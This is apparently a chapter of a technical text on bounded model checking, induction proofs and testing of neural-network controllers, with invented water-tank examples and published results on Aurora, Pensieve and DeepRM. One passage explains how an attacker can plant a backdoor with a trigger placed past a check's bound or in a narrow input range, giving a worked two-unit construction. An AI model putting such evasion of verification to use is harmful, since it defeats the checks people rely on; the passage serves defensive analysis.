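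With a limit of 15 minutes, the solver could check three steps for a simple property, concerning the states reachable from a given range, and two for a harder one, concerning whether the system could enter a particular set of states. Scheibler and colleagues then added special functions to the solver that computed the network and the physics directly, without hundreds of auxiliary variables. The solver could then check the simple property for 500 steps (ten seconds of balancing) in 75 seconds, and the harder one for 10 steps (a fifth of a second) in under two seconds, the longest run they report for it. The ranges also widened from step to step, as in the tank, and for 500 steps the solver needed numbers with 1,024 bits of precision instead of the usual 64-bit format. The team concluded that only short runs and very basic properties were feasible.

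In *A Symbolic Neural Network Representation*, Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019) avoided repeating work between steps. A piecewise-linear network divides its input space into regions and is a single linear function in each. For two-dimensional inputs, they could compute all these regions. To find the states reachable in one step, they mapped the corners of each region through its linear function and filled in the shape between them. They then checked whether the result touched an unsafe state and used it as the starting set for the next step. Because the sets are exact, this method raises no false alarms in the model, apart from any caused by rounding.

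One of the three test systems was a pendulum that a motor keeps upright. Its angle and angular velocity both started between −0.35 and 0.35, and a state counted as unsafe when either left the range from −0.5 to 0.5. The method found no violation in the first 50 steps but found one at step 51, after about half an hour of computing. ReluPlex, the SMT solver used for comparison, had to start afresh for each number of steps and completed only two steps within the one-hour limit. In an hour, the exact method verified 25 steps for a quadcopter model and 13 for a satellite model, while ReluPlex verified six and four.

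An engineer who stopped the pendulum check at step 50 would have found no failure, even though the controller fails at step 51. The method only works for two-dimensional states, and Aurora's state has 30 dimensions.

Eliyahu and colleagues chose their systems with such limits in mind. Experts had designed the inputs of these controllers by hand, so the networks could be small. Of 13 learned systems they list, seven have fewer than 100 units. They tested three: Aurora, the video streamer Pensieve, and the job scheduler DeepRM.

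whiRL was used to check four properties of Aurora. One requires the controller to eventually raise its sending rate when the network is in excellent condition. whiRL found a counterexample with k = 2, in which Aurora kept lowering the rate until it reached the minimum and stayed there. Another requires a lower rate when many packets are lost and delays are short. It failed at k = 1 because Aurora kept its rate unchanged. whiRL found no counterexample to the other two within the bounds checked. Under excellent conditions, Aurora never got stuck at exactly the same rate for any k up to 10, and under heavy loss it did not hold or raise its rate indefinitely for any k up to 8. The running time of this last check grew with k, from seconds up to k = 3 to minutes for 4 to 6 and hours for 7 and 8. It had not finished after 24 hours for 9 or 10.

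Pensieve chooses the resolution of each four-second piece of a video. For every k from 2 to 8, whiRL found a short video for which Pensieve would fetch every piece after the first (which the model takes as given) at the lowest resolution, although the connection was good enough for a higher one. The opposite error, choosing high resolutions on a bad connection, did not occur for any of these k. Eliyahu and colleagues suspect that the reward function is the cause, because it penalises interruptions heavily and gives little incentive to use spare capacity. For DeepRM, three of four properties failed at k = 1. In two of these failures, DeepRM tried to start a job when no processor time or memory was free.

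These results apply to modified versions of the three systems. Aurora's original network used a smooth function Marabou did not support, so the team replaced it with ReLU and retrained the network until it earned similar rewards. Pensieve and DeepRM sample their actions from a distribution the network computes, and the team trained versions that always take the same action in the same state. Some of the original systems also contain hand-written rules that override the network, and the check left out these rules. The counterexamples are therefore good reasons to examine the originals, but they do not prove that the originals fail.

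### Sizes and horizons in 2026

In 2021 Eliyahu and colleagues wrote that verifiers could handle networks of up to tens of thousands of units, and most work at that scale checked a single use of a network over a small region of inputs. The field has since moved to larger networks. Kaulen and colleagues report that eight teams took part in VNN-COMP in 2025. The 2026 competition had eleven teams, and its benchmarks range from ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision avoidance networks with a few hundred units each, to a vision transformer and VGG-16, an image classifier whose standard form has about 138 million parameters.

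VGG-16's inclusion in the list shows only that tools attempt it, and they may not solve every query about it. The proposer of a benchmark sets the time limits, but all its queries combined may take at most six hours, so a set of 100 gets about 3.6 minutes per query. Queries about image classifiers also tend to cover small changes to a single image. A controller's specification has to cover every state the system might reach, which is a much larger region, and the number of parameters is a poor measure of how hard that is to check.

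Progress on longer runs is harder to measure. VNN-COMP counts solved queries and does not measure how many steps a tool can unroll. Ladner and colleagues report that every benchmark in the main track now has a version in VNN-LIB 2.0, which at least makes questions about unrolling easier to pose. A separate competition covers controllers together with the processes they control. In 2026, four reachability tools worked on 12 such benchmarks (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026, *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*).

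The number of steps a check can cover depends on both the system and the property. On the same cart, the longest checks were 500 steps for one property and 10 for another. The exact checks of 2019 and 2021 covered between about 8 and 51 steps, on networks and states chosen to be small. Faster verifiers have probably raised these figures, but the number of possible patterns still grows exponentially with the number of steps.

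Large language models are far beyond this range. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters in 2020, more than a thousand times as many as VGG-16. It also produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and takes each token back as input before producing the next. A bounded check of a 500-token answer would therefore unroll the whole model 500 times, over an enormous number of possible prompts. Nobody has a formula for most of what people want from such a model, just as nobody has one for the pedestrian in the camera image. Engineers who want to verify a system built around a language model have to choose a different fragment, such as the filter that checks the model's actions.

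### Sorting counterexamples

When the solver returns a counterexample, the engineer first runs the network on the reported inputs to check whether it gives the reported outputs. The solver and the software that runs the network may round differently, so a violation by a millionth can disappear. Ladner and colleagues tightened the competition's rules for this reason. In earlier years a counterexample could miss the conditions by a small tolerance, but a tolerance on the inputs enlarges the region being checked. A property can then hold for the original region and fail for the larger one, so one tool can correctly verify the property while another correctly reports a counterexample.

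Since 2026, the input must lie exactly within the stated region, and the organisers compute the output with one fixed version of the software. If the output falls short of a violation by at most 0.0001, the tool still gets its points, but its answer can't overrule another tool's proof. The tank's counterexample exceeds the limit by 0.05, far more than rounding error could cause.

Next, the engineer replays the whole run in the real system, or in a detailed simulator if the real run would be dangerous. For the tank, this means filling it to level 1, connecting network A and watching for eleven steps. The counterexample has three possible explanations.

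The controller may have a real fault, in which case the level in the real tank also passes 10. Network A has this fault if the model is accurate, because its outflow matches the inflow only at a level of 11, where 0.25·(11 − 7) = 1. The level keeps climbing towards 11, so a longer run would not bring it back down.

Alternatively, the run may be an artefact of the model. Suppose the engineer measures the inflow and finds that it never exceeds 0.7 units per step. The level then stops rising at or below 9.8, so the reported run cannot happen. A permissive transition relation produces many such artefacts. Pensieve's inputs, for example, include both the download times and the download speeds of earlier pieces of video. Given a piece's size, each determines the other, but many verifiers cannot express this relation because it is not linear. A solver free to choose both might report a piece that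 arrived quickly at a low speed. Eliyahu and his co-authors avoided this by fixing one of the two in their queries.

The last possibility is that the specification is wrong, and the run does happen but is harmless. For example, the rim of the tank might be at 12, and someone might have copied the limit of 10 from the manual for a smaller tank. Network A would then be acceptable, since the level never exceeds 11.

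Engineers can be tempted to classify an awkward counterexample as an artefact because they can then leave the controller as it is, so they should support each new assumption with evidence from outside the check, such as the inflow measurements. An assumption supported only by the fact that it removes the counterexample may hide a real fault, as x ≤ 7 did.

### Repairing and checking again

Eliyahu and colleagues describe three uses for a real counterexample. Engineers can use it to show that the network needs more training or more data, add it to the training data, or use it to identify where a hand-written rule should override the network.

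More training does not always help. Eliyahu and colleagues retrained Aurora over seven episodes and Pensieve over ten, and ran whiRL during training as an acceptance test. After the first episode, Aurora already satisfied the two properties that the finished network satisfies, and it never satisfied the other two. Pensieve showed the same pattern. They think this happens because the reward functions penalize a few situations severely, so the network quickly learns to avoid these but not the rest. If they are right, changing the reward or adding an override is a better fix than training for longer.

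Adding the counterexample to the training data also has limits, because training works on single points and the specification covers a continuous range. A network retrained on the eleven levels in the tank's failing run might behave well at those levels and still fail when the tank starts at 0.9, because that run passes through different levels. The engineer can alternate between training and verification, but Sotoudeh and Thakur point out that this loop is slow and may never end.

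A proposed method called patching changes a few weights directly. It translates a requirement on a whole region into conditions on finitely many points, then looks for the weight changes that satisfy the most conditions. In a test on an ACAS Xu network, one patch was meant to make the boundary between sharp left and sharp right turns symmetrical. Changing five weights raised the share of conditions met from 88.5% to 97.0%. At a higher flying speed that the patch had not targeted, the share also rose, from 88.9% to 95.6%, but a small area appeared where the network advised a sharp right turn, surrounded by an area where it advised a gentle left.

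Because a repair can cause new faults elsewhere, the engineer has to recheck every property from every permitted starting state up to the full bound, not just rerun the case that failed. If the repair changed the model or the specification rather than the network, the engineer must also repeat the tests of the harness, because a new assumption may have made the harness vacuous. Network A can serve as a planted fault in these tests. If a revised harness for the same tank, with the same inflow and limit, passes network A at K = 11, the revision has removed the dangerous runs.

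## What a run without counterexamples certifies

The clean result for tank network A at K = 10 proves that, in the model the harness describes, no permitted run exceeds the limit within ten steps. This covers infinitely many runs, and no later test of the same model can contradict it unless the solver has a fault. The result does not cover step 11, where network A exceeds the limit. Nor does it cover tanks with a different inflow or any property the engineer did not write down.

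*Modal Object Diagrams* (2014) makes the same distinction for software designs. Its checks use Alloy, a language for describing such designs. Alloy's analysis tool turns a design into a SAT problem and searches every case up to a scope, which is a limit on the number of objects of each kind. A design can satisfy an invariant at scope k and violate it beyond that scope, so the analysis is sound and complete only within the scope.

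### Timeouts, unknown answers and random tests

A result is clean only if the search finished. whiRL's check of Aurora under heavy loss, for example, ran out of time at k = 9 and 10, so it gives no information about those two bounds. An "unknown" from bound propagation is equally uninformative. If a report records all these outcomes as "no violation found", readers cannot tell which bounds the solver covered.

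Random testing that finds no failures supports a different kind of claim, an upper bound on the failure rate. Suppose a fault appears in a fraction r of runs drawn from some distribution. The probability that N independent runs all miss it is (1 − r)ᴺ. Setting this to 5% gives r ≈ 3/N, known as the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean runs, the failure rate is below about 0.1% at 95% confidence, because a higher rate would produce 3,000 clean runs less than 5% of the time.

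That figure applies only to the distribution from which the tester drew. Suppose another invented controller holds the tank's level steady except between 0.5 and 0.5001, where it pumps in enough water to flood the tank. If the tester picks starting levels uniformly at random from 0 to 1, 3,000 runs miss the fault about 74% of the time. A solver finds it with K = 1. Conversely, Network A passes the exhaustive check of ten steps, but a single simulation of twelve steps from any permitted starting level exposes the failure.

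*The Output-Space Hypothesis* (Biberstein, Devietti and Naik, 2026) shows how badly the choice of distribution can mislead. The paper examines 6,988 GPU programs written by AI agents, all of which had passed random tests by matching a reference program's outputs to within a small tolerance. It reports that 600 of them (8.6%) were faulty.

In one case a loop stopped a step early, so the program added up only half of a column of numbers. The next operation, the GELU function, returns values close to zero for strongly negative inputs. With the usual random inputs, both the full sum and the half sum were strongly negative, so the outputs were nearly the same. The error would exceed the tolerance only if the half sum rose above about −2.7, and in 400,000 sampled output positions it never rose above −3.7. For inputs with larger positive values, the same program is wrong everywhere.

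The tool Dirigo reverses the search by fixing one position in the output and using an SMT solver to check whether any input can make the two programs differ there. This works well when few inputs trigger a fault but the fault affects many output positions, as was the case for most of the faults tested. Dirigo found 97.3% of these faults within two minutes.

### When the bound covers everything

A run without counterexamples is a full proof when no execution continues past the bound. This holds for any property of a single use of the network, such as the condition on the car's steering in the work of Daggitt and colleagues, because there are no later steps to check.

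A bounded check can also be a proof when the task has a fixed length. If someone emptied the invented tank after every ten steps, the check at K = 10 would prove network A safe. Unwinding assertions provide the same benefit for conventional programs. The programs that Biberstein and colleagues studied always perform the same operations on arrays of the same size, whatever numbers the arrays contain. Dirigo could therefore check every output position of 1,646 of them and establish that they match the reference, although it treats the numbers as exact and so ignores rounding.

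For systems that run indefinitely, the engineer needs a completeness threshold. One of the two quantities that can supply it is the reachability diameter, the smallest number of steps within which a system can reach all its reachable states. The diameter is 1 for the two processes that share a resource, but the planted fault raises it to 2, so the check at k = 1 found no counterexample but did not prove the faulty version safe.

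The recurrence diameter is the length of the longest run that visits no state twice. It is never smaller than the reachability diameter, because the shortest run to any state contains no repeats. For example, a lift that starts on the ground floor of an eight-storey building and can travel between any two floors in one step has a reachability diameter of 1, because every floor is at most one step away. But the lift can take seven steps to visit all eight floors without repeating one, so its recurrence diameter is 7.

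The smaller number is enough for a safety property. *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* (2024) explains that simple liveness properties need the larger one. The loop that refutes such a property may have to pass through many different states before it closes.

*Computing Plan-Length Bounds Using Lengths of Longest Paths* (2020) notes that the recurrence diameter can be larger than the reachability diameter by a factor exponential in the number of state variables. If the lift's building had one floor for each combination of 20 bits, the reachability diameter would still be 1, but the recurrence diameter would be 1,048,575.

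The smaller number is hard to find. According to *Structure-Aware Computing, Partial Quantifier Elimination And SAT* (2024), existing methods for circuits essentially compute the set of all reachable states, which does not scale. An engineer who had that set could search it directly for bad states and would not need a bounded check. A SAT solver can find the recurrence diameter by searching for ever longer runs whose states all differ, but the result is often far too large to use as a bound. *Cost Optimal Planning as Satisfiability* (2021) also points out that computing the recurrence diameter is NP-hard even given an explicit list of every state and transition. It is NEXP-hard, which is much worse, when a compact description defines them, as in most real systems.

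Some systems have small thresholds. *Survey on Parameterized Verification with Threshold Automata and the Byzantine Model Checker* (2020) covers algorithms that let a group of computers coordinate even if some fail. For the synchronous algorithms in the literature, in which all computers move in step, the diameter was between 1 and 8. An SMT-based procedure found these values automatically by trying one candidate after another. A short bounded check then proves a safety property for groups of any size.

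Instance size can also have a threshold, called a cutoff. If a property holds for all instances up to the cutoff, it holds for all larger ones. A small-model theorem provides a cutoff for a class of formulas. Momtahan's *Towards A Small Model Theorem for Alloy* outlines one that covers some Alloy formulas.

A simple case shows why such theorems are possible. Suppose the links in a computer network always run both ways, and if a is linked to b and b to c, then a is linked to c. The claim is that any two computers linked to the same third computer are linked to each other. A counterexample would involve only three computers. Deleting all the others would leave it intact, because the two assumptions only concern computers that are present. So if no network of up to three computers violates the claim, no network does. The argument fails if an assumption requires something to exist, for example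 that every computer has a backup, because the deletion might remove the backup.

No general method can determine whether a given size is enough. Oetsch, Prischink and colleagues (2012) prove in *On the Small-Scope Hypothesis for Testing Answer-Set Programs* that this question is undecidable even for a very restricted kind of logic program.

### States that never repeat

Every threshold based on a diameter works only if the system eventually runs out of new states, and a system with real-valued states usually doesn't. With network A, the tank's level rises towards 11 on every step but never reaches it. Every step therefore reaches levels that no earlier step could, so neither diameter is finite.

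A computer stores the level as a 64-bit number, so there are finitely many states and a threshold exists. But the only obvious upper bound on the threshold is the number of possible values, about 1.8 × 10¹⁹.

There are exceptions. *Bounded Model Checking of Max-Plus Linear Systems via Predicate Abstractions* (2019) studies systems in which every new value is a maximum of sums, as when a train leaves once the latest of its connecting trains has arrived. Some of these systems settle into a repeating pattern of length c after a start-up phase of k₀ steps. If the engineer groups the real-valued states into finitely many classes by the conditions that matter for the property, checking k₀ + c steps is enough for a proof. There is no reason to expect such a pattern in a trained network. For most learned controllers, the engineer has to use another argument, such as induction, or accept a result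 that holds only up to the chosen bound.

### The small-scope hypothesis

Engineers who accept such a bound often appeal to the small-scope hypothesis, which holds that most bugs have a small counterexample, so a search through all small cases is likely to find them. Daniel Jackson, who created Alloy, put it forward as the reason for the tool's design. Tests written by hand would cover almost none of these cases because there are so many. A relation among five objects can hold or fail for each of 25 pairs, so a design with five such relations has 2¹²⁵ possible states, about 4 × 10³⁷.

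*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes two projects in which Alloy's solver quickly struggled with large graphs, and reports that this "turned out not to matter much". This is encouraging, but it only accounts for the defects that someone found, and the same search would have missed any defect that appears only in large instances.

Researchers have therefore tested the hypothesis by planting faults in programs. In *An Evaluation of Exhaustive Testing for Data Structures* (2003), Marinov, Andoni and colleagues generated between 205 and 297 mutants for each of ten Java data structures, including search trees, heaps and linked lists. A mutant is a copy of the program with a small change, such as a swapped variable or "<" in place of "≤". The researchers ran every mutant on all valid inputs up to a certain size and compared its output with that of the original program.

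At the largest reported sizes, scopes of 5 to 7, the tests caught 88.9% to 99.6% of the mutants. Many of the surviving mutants probably contained no fault, because changing a program's text does not always change its behaviour. The two worst cases were a heap and a tree-based map. All the surviving heap mutants that the team inspected were equivalent to the original program, but the team could not be certain about those for the map.

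A check limited to trees with four nodes can miss a fault that first appears with five, as one mutant shows. The original method removes an element from a search tree, using a loop that walks down the tree one node at a time. The mutant returns to the same starting node on every pass. The loop runs at most once on trees with up to four nodes, so the two programs behave identically on them. On one five-node tree the loop should run twice, but the mutant never stops. Trees with four nodes already exercise every line of the method, so a tester who relied on code coverage would have stopped too early.

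Marinov and colleagues also compared exhaustive tests with random ones. They took all inputs up to one size, then drew the same number of inputs at random from the next size up. The exhaustive tests caught more mutants for five data structures, but by one percentage point or less. The random tests caught more for two, by about two points in one case and more than five in the other. The remaining three were ties. They conclude that exhaustive testing can beat random testing with larger inputs, but this comparison adds little to the case for small scopes, which depends on the high catch rates.

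Oetsch and colleagues repeated the experiment with answer-set programs, which state a problem as logical rules that a solver uses to find solutions. They used 20 problems from a programming competition, with up to 300 mutants each, and measured scope as the number of different constants in the input. The table shows the share of mutants caught in five of the problems.

| Problem | Smallest scope shown | Next scope | Largest scope shown |
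|---|---|---|---|
| Reachability in a graph | 25% (1 constant) | 96% (2) | 100% (3) |
| Graph colouring | 22% (2) | 43% (3) | 95% (4) |
| Knight's tour | 0% (5) | 77% (6) | 78% (7) |
| Solitaire | 4% (4) | 96% (6) | 97% (8) |
| Labyrinth | 6% (6) | 7% (7) | 94% (8) |

Tests at the largest scopes caught between 67% and 100% of the mutants in each of the 20 problems. Oetsch and colleagues attribute most of the remainder to mutants without a fault, based partly on samples they checked by hand. This is less certain for some problems, because the catch rate was still rising at the largest scope they report. In Sokoban, for example, the last increase in scope raised the rate from 84% to 94%.

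The results support the hypothesis in that a small scope was usually enough, but the catch rate often jumps suddenly as the scope grows. An engineer who had checked the labyrinth program with up to seven constants would have missed almost every fault, and a clean result at seven would have looked the same as a clean result at eight. As a rule of thumb for their programs, Oetsch and colleagues suggest a scope larger than the number of constants already in the program plus the largest number of variables in any rule, but nobody has a similar rule for neural networks.

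A third experiment, in *Finding Bugs with Specification-Based Testing is Easy!* (2021), found that 23 of 31 benchmark programs gave the best results at a medium scope. Larger scopes often reached the 60-second limit, so this result reflects the time limit as much as the location of faults. For a program that plays noughts and crosses, no valid input existed until the arrays had nine elements, so a run at any smaller scope would have been vacuous. The testing tool never caught 326 of the mutants. Of 33 inspected by hand, nine contained a detectable fault. If that sample is representative, the tool missed about 90 detectable faults.

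### From programming slips to trained networks

The mistakes planted in all three experiments were the kind a programmer makes. A plausible reason such mistakes show up early is that people write general rules, so the same few lines of code handle a list of three elements and a list of three thousand. If a rule is wrong, the smallest instance that uses it will often reveal the error.

Training does not produce rules of this kind. A ReLU network can be right in one linear region and wrong in the next. Size also has no obvious counterpart, because a network's input always has the same number of entries. The closest equivalent is the length of the run, and the early evidence on that is discouraging, since the pendulum did not fail until step 51.

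Someone who tampers with training can make things worse by planting a backdoor, a fault that appears only when a chosen trigger occurs. If the attacker knows the bound, the trigger can lie beyond it. For the invented tank, two ReLU units are enough:

N(x) = 0.99 − 99·max(0, x − 9) + 99·max(0, x − 9.01)

This controller releases 0.99 units per step at levels up to 9, so the water rises by 0.01 per step. At 9.01 and above, it releases nothing. The run from level 1 reaches 9 after 800 steps and 10.01 at step 802, and every other run fails later. A bounded check therefore finds no counterexample for any K up to 801. A single 902-step simulation from any permitted starting level would reveal the fault. But an attacker can evade both methods by combining a late trigger with a narrow one, such as the range from 0.5 to 0.5001.

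A limit on how steeply the network's output can change makes narrow triggers harder to hide. Aguilar Martín (2026), in *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule*, proves a bound of this kind. Suppose two functions differ by η at some point, and neither changes by more than L per unit of distance. Moving a distance r away from that point can shrink the difference by at most 2Lr. The functions must therefore still differ by more than ε at every point closer than

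(η − ε) / 2L

Suppose the controller that floods the tank is wrong by 11 units at its worst point. If neither it nor the correct controller had a slope above 10, it would be wrong by more than one unit everywhere within a distance of 0.5, and a few random tests would find the fault. This protection from limiting the slope weakens quickly as the number of inputs grows, because the volume guaranteed to contain errors that large is proportional to ((η − ε)/L) raised to the number of dimensions. For Aurora's 30 inputs, that volume can be a negligible part of the whole space. Limiting the slope also does nothing against late triggers.

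The experiments in the same preprint show what happens when the tests miss a rare behaviour. A language model wrote a program to simulate a physical system from sampled runs, and the program passed if it reproduced those runs. A planner then used the program to choose actions. In one system, a cart could earn a small reward by moving left or a larger one behind a wall to the right. Depending on the wall's position, between 0.24% and 31.7% of randomly driven runs touched it. At the lowest rate, a tester would need about 1,250 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one contact.

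For the cart, and for a pendulum with a stop, whenever the sample contained no contact, the resulting program passed the acceptance test but left out the obstacle. The planner then drove the cart into the wall in every episode, because the program predicted that the cart would coast through to the larger reward. The rule of three had held for random driving, but a planner steers toward states where the program predicts reward. Aguilar Martín calculates that the acceptance test could guarantee correct predictions for only about 2% of the planner's queries.

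More evidence helped in some cases. Models from the GPT-5 family wrote the exact rule in 105 of 111 attempts when the sample included a contact with the wall or the stop. None of 156 attempts recovered the exact rule when the obstacle was a two-dimensional region, such as a disc.

These results come from programs that a language model wrote and that passed random tests, so they do not measure how often a network fails after a clean bounded check. A bounded check has a clear advantage over random tests because it covers every state within its bound, including those a planner would steer to. But like random tests, it cannot find failures that depend on something missing from the engineer's model, such as a collision with a wall that the model of the cart leaves out.

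### The clean result as evidence

An engineer who cannot reach a threshold may still want to know how much a clean result should raise confidence in the controller. Let p be the probability, before the check, that the controller has a fault, and let q be the share of such faults that produce a violation within the bound. The check comes out clean in two situations. Either there is no fault, which has probability 1 − p, or there is one that lies beyond the bound, which has probability p(1 − q). The two add up to 1 − pq, so after a clean result the probability of a fault is

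p(1 − q) / (1 − pq)

For p = 0.3, this probability is about 0.04 if q = 0.9 and about 0.18 if q = 0.5. It falls to zero if the bound is a completeness threshold (q = 1) and stays at p if the bound is too short to show any of the faults (q = 0).

Engineers seldom know q, because it depends on the faults that this kind of controller tends to have, including faults nobody has seen yet. Mutation tests provide an estimate, but only for planted faults, and a small change of scope can change the estimate greatly. If the catch rates for the labyrinth program are used for q, a clean result with seven constants lowers a prior of 0.3 to only 0.28, whereas one with eight lowers it to about 0.03. For trained networks, an engineer could collect earlier versions that failed and count how many fail within the bound. That count is useful only if the next version fails in similar ways, and it leaves out failures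 that appeared too late for anyone to record.

Repair makes q harder to estimate. If 30 of 100 candidate networks are faulty and a check exposes 27 of them, discarding those 27 leaves 3 faulty networks among the remaining 73, or about 4%, as the formula predicts. If the engineer instead retrains the 27 until they pass, some repairs may only delay the failure past the bound. If this happens in nine cases, all 100 networks now pass but 12 are faulty. A clean result is therefore weaker evidence when the engineer has used the same check to train or repair the controller. The engineer can reduce the problem by reserving a longer check, or a separate set of long simulations, for the final version.

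Some people in the field hold that a clean result certifies nothing beyond its bound, and as a claim about proof this is right. *Linear Encodings of Bounded LTL Model Checking* takes this position on the basic form of the method, and *Semi-Automated Modular Formal Verification of Critical Software* likewise warns against simply extending bounded guarantees to the whole system. The controller that fails at step 802 shows that even a very long clean run proves nothing about later steps.

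Others treat the result as grounds for some confidence. Momtahan, for example, appeals to the small-scope hypothesis when he writes that Alloy's tool "can improve confidence in a formula". This is also reasonable, because engineers must decide which designs to pursue before they have proofs, and when a search that would have exposed most faults finds none, that is evidence that the design has none. Momtahan still wants to rely on the hypothesis as little as possible, so he looks for thresholds.

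The disagreement matters most when nobody can defend a value for q. The mutation experiments support a high q for data structures and logic programs when the scope is well chosen, but there is no comparable evidence for learned controllers, where an attacker can deliberately push q towards zero. A clean result is then a good reason to go on to the proof, but a safety case for a controller that runs for years should not assign that result a number.

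## Extending a bounded result to all run lengths

A bounded check of the tank, however long, leaves longer runs unchecked. Induction covers runs of every length with an argument about a single step. If every initial state is good, and every step from a good state leads to another good state, then no run of any length contains a bad state.

### Induction in one step

A solver can check both conditions. With I, T and B as before, the engineer asks it for a violation of each:

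I(s) ∧ B(s)

¬B(s) ∧ T(s, s′) ∧ B(s′)

If the solver returns UNSAT for both, the specification holds for runs of every length. This can save a lot of work. Suppose a program counts from 0 to one billion, returns to 0 and repeats, and the specification is that the counter never exceeds one billion. A bounded check needs a billion steps to cover every value, but induction needs only one, because a counter below one billion rises by 1 and a counter at one billion returns to 0.

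For the tank, the first condition is obvious, since the starting levels lie between 0 and 1. The second becomes

x ≤ 10 ∧ x′ = x + 1 − N(x) ∧ x′ > 10

With network A, the solver finds a solution at once. At x = 9.8 the outflow is 0.25·(9.8 − 7) = 0.7, so the next level is 10.1. The bounded search needed eleven steps and eleven copies of the network to expose the same weakness.

This solution is a counterexample to induction, a step from a good state to a bad one whose starting state may be unreachable. It does not by itself refute the specification, because the formula does not require the level ever to reach 9.8. With network A, a tank that starts at about 0.21 does reach 9.8 after eleven steps and passes the limit on the twelfth, but the engineer needs a bounded check or a simulation to find that out.

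### Longer histories

When the one-step query fails because of an unreachable state, k-induction may still succeed. It requires k good states in a row before the violation, instead of one. The base case checks the first k states of every run:

I(s₀) ∧ T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₂, sₖ₋₁) ∧ (B(s₀) ∨ … ∨ B(sₖ₋₁))

The step starts anywhere:

T(s₀, s₁) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬B(s₀) ∧ … ∧ ¬B(sₖ₋₁) ∧ B(sₖ)

If both formulas are unsatisfiable, no run reaches a bad state. Suppose one did, and take its first bad state. The base case rules out the first k positions, so at least k good states come before the bad one. The last k of these, together with the bad state, would satisfy the step formula, which contradicts the solver's answer.

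The base case is an ordinary bounded check, so an engineer whose check found no violations already has half of the proof. The step formula leaves out I, so its k states can come from any point in a run, and the result extends past the bound. Leaving out I also weakens the method, because the formula allows sequences of k states that occur in no run.

A larger k removes some of these spurious counterexamples. Suppose only one good state leads to a bad state, and that good state has no good predecessor. The induction step fails for k = 1 but succeeds for k = 2, because a counterexample would then need two consecutive good states before the bad one.

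### A safe controller that k-induction cannot prove

Sometimes no k is large enough. Consider a third invented controller for the tank, network C:

N(x) = 0.5·max(0, x − 7) − 5·max(0, x − 9.5)

The valve opens at level 7, and the outflow grows twice as fast as with network A. Above 9.5 the second unit reduces the outflow, and above about 9.78 the controller pumps water in. The next level is therefore x + 1 up to level 7, 0.5x + 4.5 from 7 to 9.5, and 5.5x − 43 above 9.5.

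Network C is safe from any permitted start. The level rises by one per step until it lies between 7 and 8. After that, each step halves the distance to 9, so the level never reaches it.

The one-step query still fails, because a level of 9.9 leads to 11.45. Increasing k does not help. At a balance point of about 9.556, the outflow equals the inflow and the level stays constant. From any level slightly above it, the distance to the balance point grows by a factor of 5.5 on each step. A run that starts at 9.57 continues to 9.635, 9.993 and 11.96, which is three good states followed by a bad one, so k = 3 fails. Larger values of k fail too, because the solver can choose a start closer to the balance point. For k = 10, a start 0.00000005 above it is close enough.

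A common remedy is to require all the states in the step formula to differ. Ivrii of IBM and a co-author note that this restriction makes k-induction complete, meaning that every true safety property can be proved with some k. That works when a system has finitely many states, but the false leads for network C never repeat a level, so the restriction excludes none of them.

The engineer can instead prove a stronger condition by replacing x ≤ 10 with x ≤ 9 and running the one-step query again. Levels up to 7 lead to at most 8, and levels between 7 and 9 lead to at most 0.5·9 + 4.5 = 9, so no step leaves the set x ≤ 9. The starting levels also lie inside this set, which makes x ≤ 9 an inductive invariant. Since every level in the set is below 10, this proves the limit for runs of any length, which k-induction could not do for any k.

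The failed attempts are still worth reading because they show that if rain or a burst pipe raised the water level in the real tank to 9.57, network C would flood it three steps later. The model allows no such disturbance, so the proof does not cover it.

### whiRL 2.0

The first version of whiRL could refute a property of a learned controller but could not prove that one holds for runs of every length. Amir and colleagues added such proofs in whiRL 2.0, later in 2021. For a given k, the tool runs a bounded check. If this finds a violation, the property is false. Otherwise the tool tries k-induction, and if that succeeds, the property is true. If k-induction fails, the tool raises k by one and repeats both steps, until it runs out of time.

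The method also covers liveness properties. Write G(s) for "s is a good state". The tool then looks for k consecutive states, starting anywhere, none of which is good:

T(s₁, s₂) ∧ … ∧ T(sₖ₋₁, sₖ) ∧ ¬G(s₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(sₖ)

If no such sequence exists, at least one of any k consecutive states is good. This is more than liveness requires, because it sets a deadline.

Amir and colleagues proved two liveness properties of Aurora, a congestion controller that sets a computer's sending rate. The first is that Aurora eventually raises its rate when the last ten measurements all show excellent conditions. This proof needed k = 2 and took a few seconds. The second is that Aurora eventually lowers its rate when the computer has been sending at least twice as fast as data arrives, while delays stay short. This proof needed k = 5 and took about 4.5 hours. A congestion controller should recover from any situation,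 so the model treats every state as initial, and unreachable starting states were not a problem for either proof.

The first of these results appears to conflict with the earlier counterexample, in which Aurora lowered its rate to the minimum under excellent conditions and stayed there. Amir and colleagues present the property as unchanged and do not discuss the difference. They may have used a different trained network or a narrower definition of excellent conditions.

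For the video streamer Pensieve, whiRL 2.0 proved with k = 1, in about 20 minutes, that the controller does not favour the highest resolution when downloads are slow. The proof assumes that each four-second piece of video takes between 4 and 15 seconds to download. Each query gave all eight recent pieces the same download time, which increased in steps of 0.1 seconds across queries, so the proof does not cover connections whose speed varies from piece to piece.

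Amir and colleagues analyzed the job scheduler DeepRM using abstraction, which means dropping inputs that may not matter. They allowed any level of resource use and proved that, whenever the queue holds identical jobs, DeepRM ranks starting the second job above waiting. The earlier counterexamples, in which it tried to start a job with no resources free, were therefore examples of a general pattern in which the network ignored resource levels altogether. An engineer who had added those few cases to the training data might have mistaken them for rare errors.

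### Larger systems after whiRL

Mandal and colleagues applied k-induction to their spacecraft in 2024. They wanted to prove that it eventually docks, so they looked for a quantity that always falls. The distance to the target doesn't always fall, because the craft sometimes has to move away first, so they used a weaker property: within k steps, either the distance or the speed falls by at least a fixed amount ε. They measured both as sums of absolute values, which keeps the formulas linear. If the distance never fell, the speed would have to keep falling until it was negative, which is impossible, so the craft must at some point start moving towards its target.

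The proof failed for their first controller. In many regions of the state space, the solver found counterexamples for every k they tried. In one counterexample, the craft drifted steadily away for many steps before turning round. They then changed the controller to suit the proof by shrinking the network, rewarding it for reducing the same measure of distance that the proof uses, and removing its speed limit from the inputs.

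Mandal and colleagues split the new controller's state space into 71 regions, and the solver proved the property in each, with k between 1 and 12. The regions near the target were the hardest. This does not prove that the craft will dock, because a craft that starts to approach could stop or turn away. They state the missing property, that an approaching craft keeps getting closer, and leave its proof to future work.

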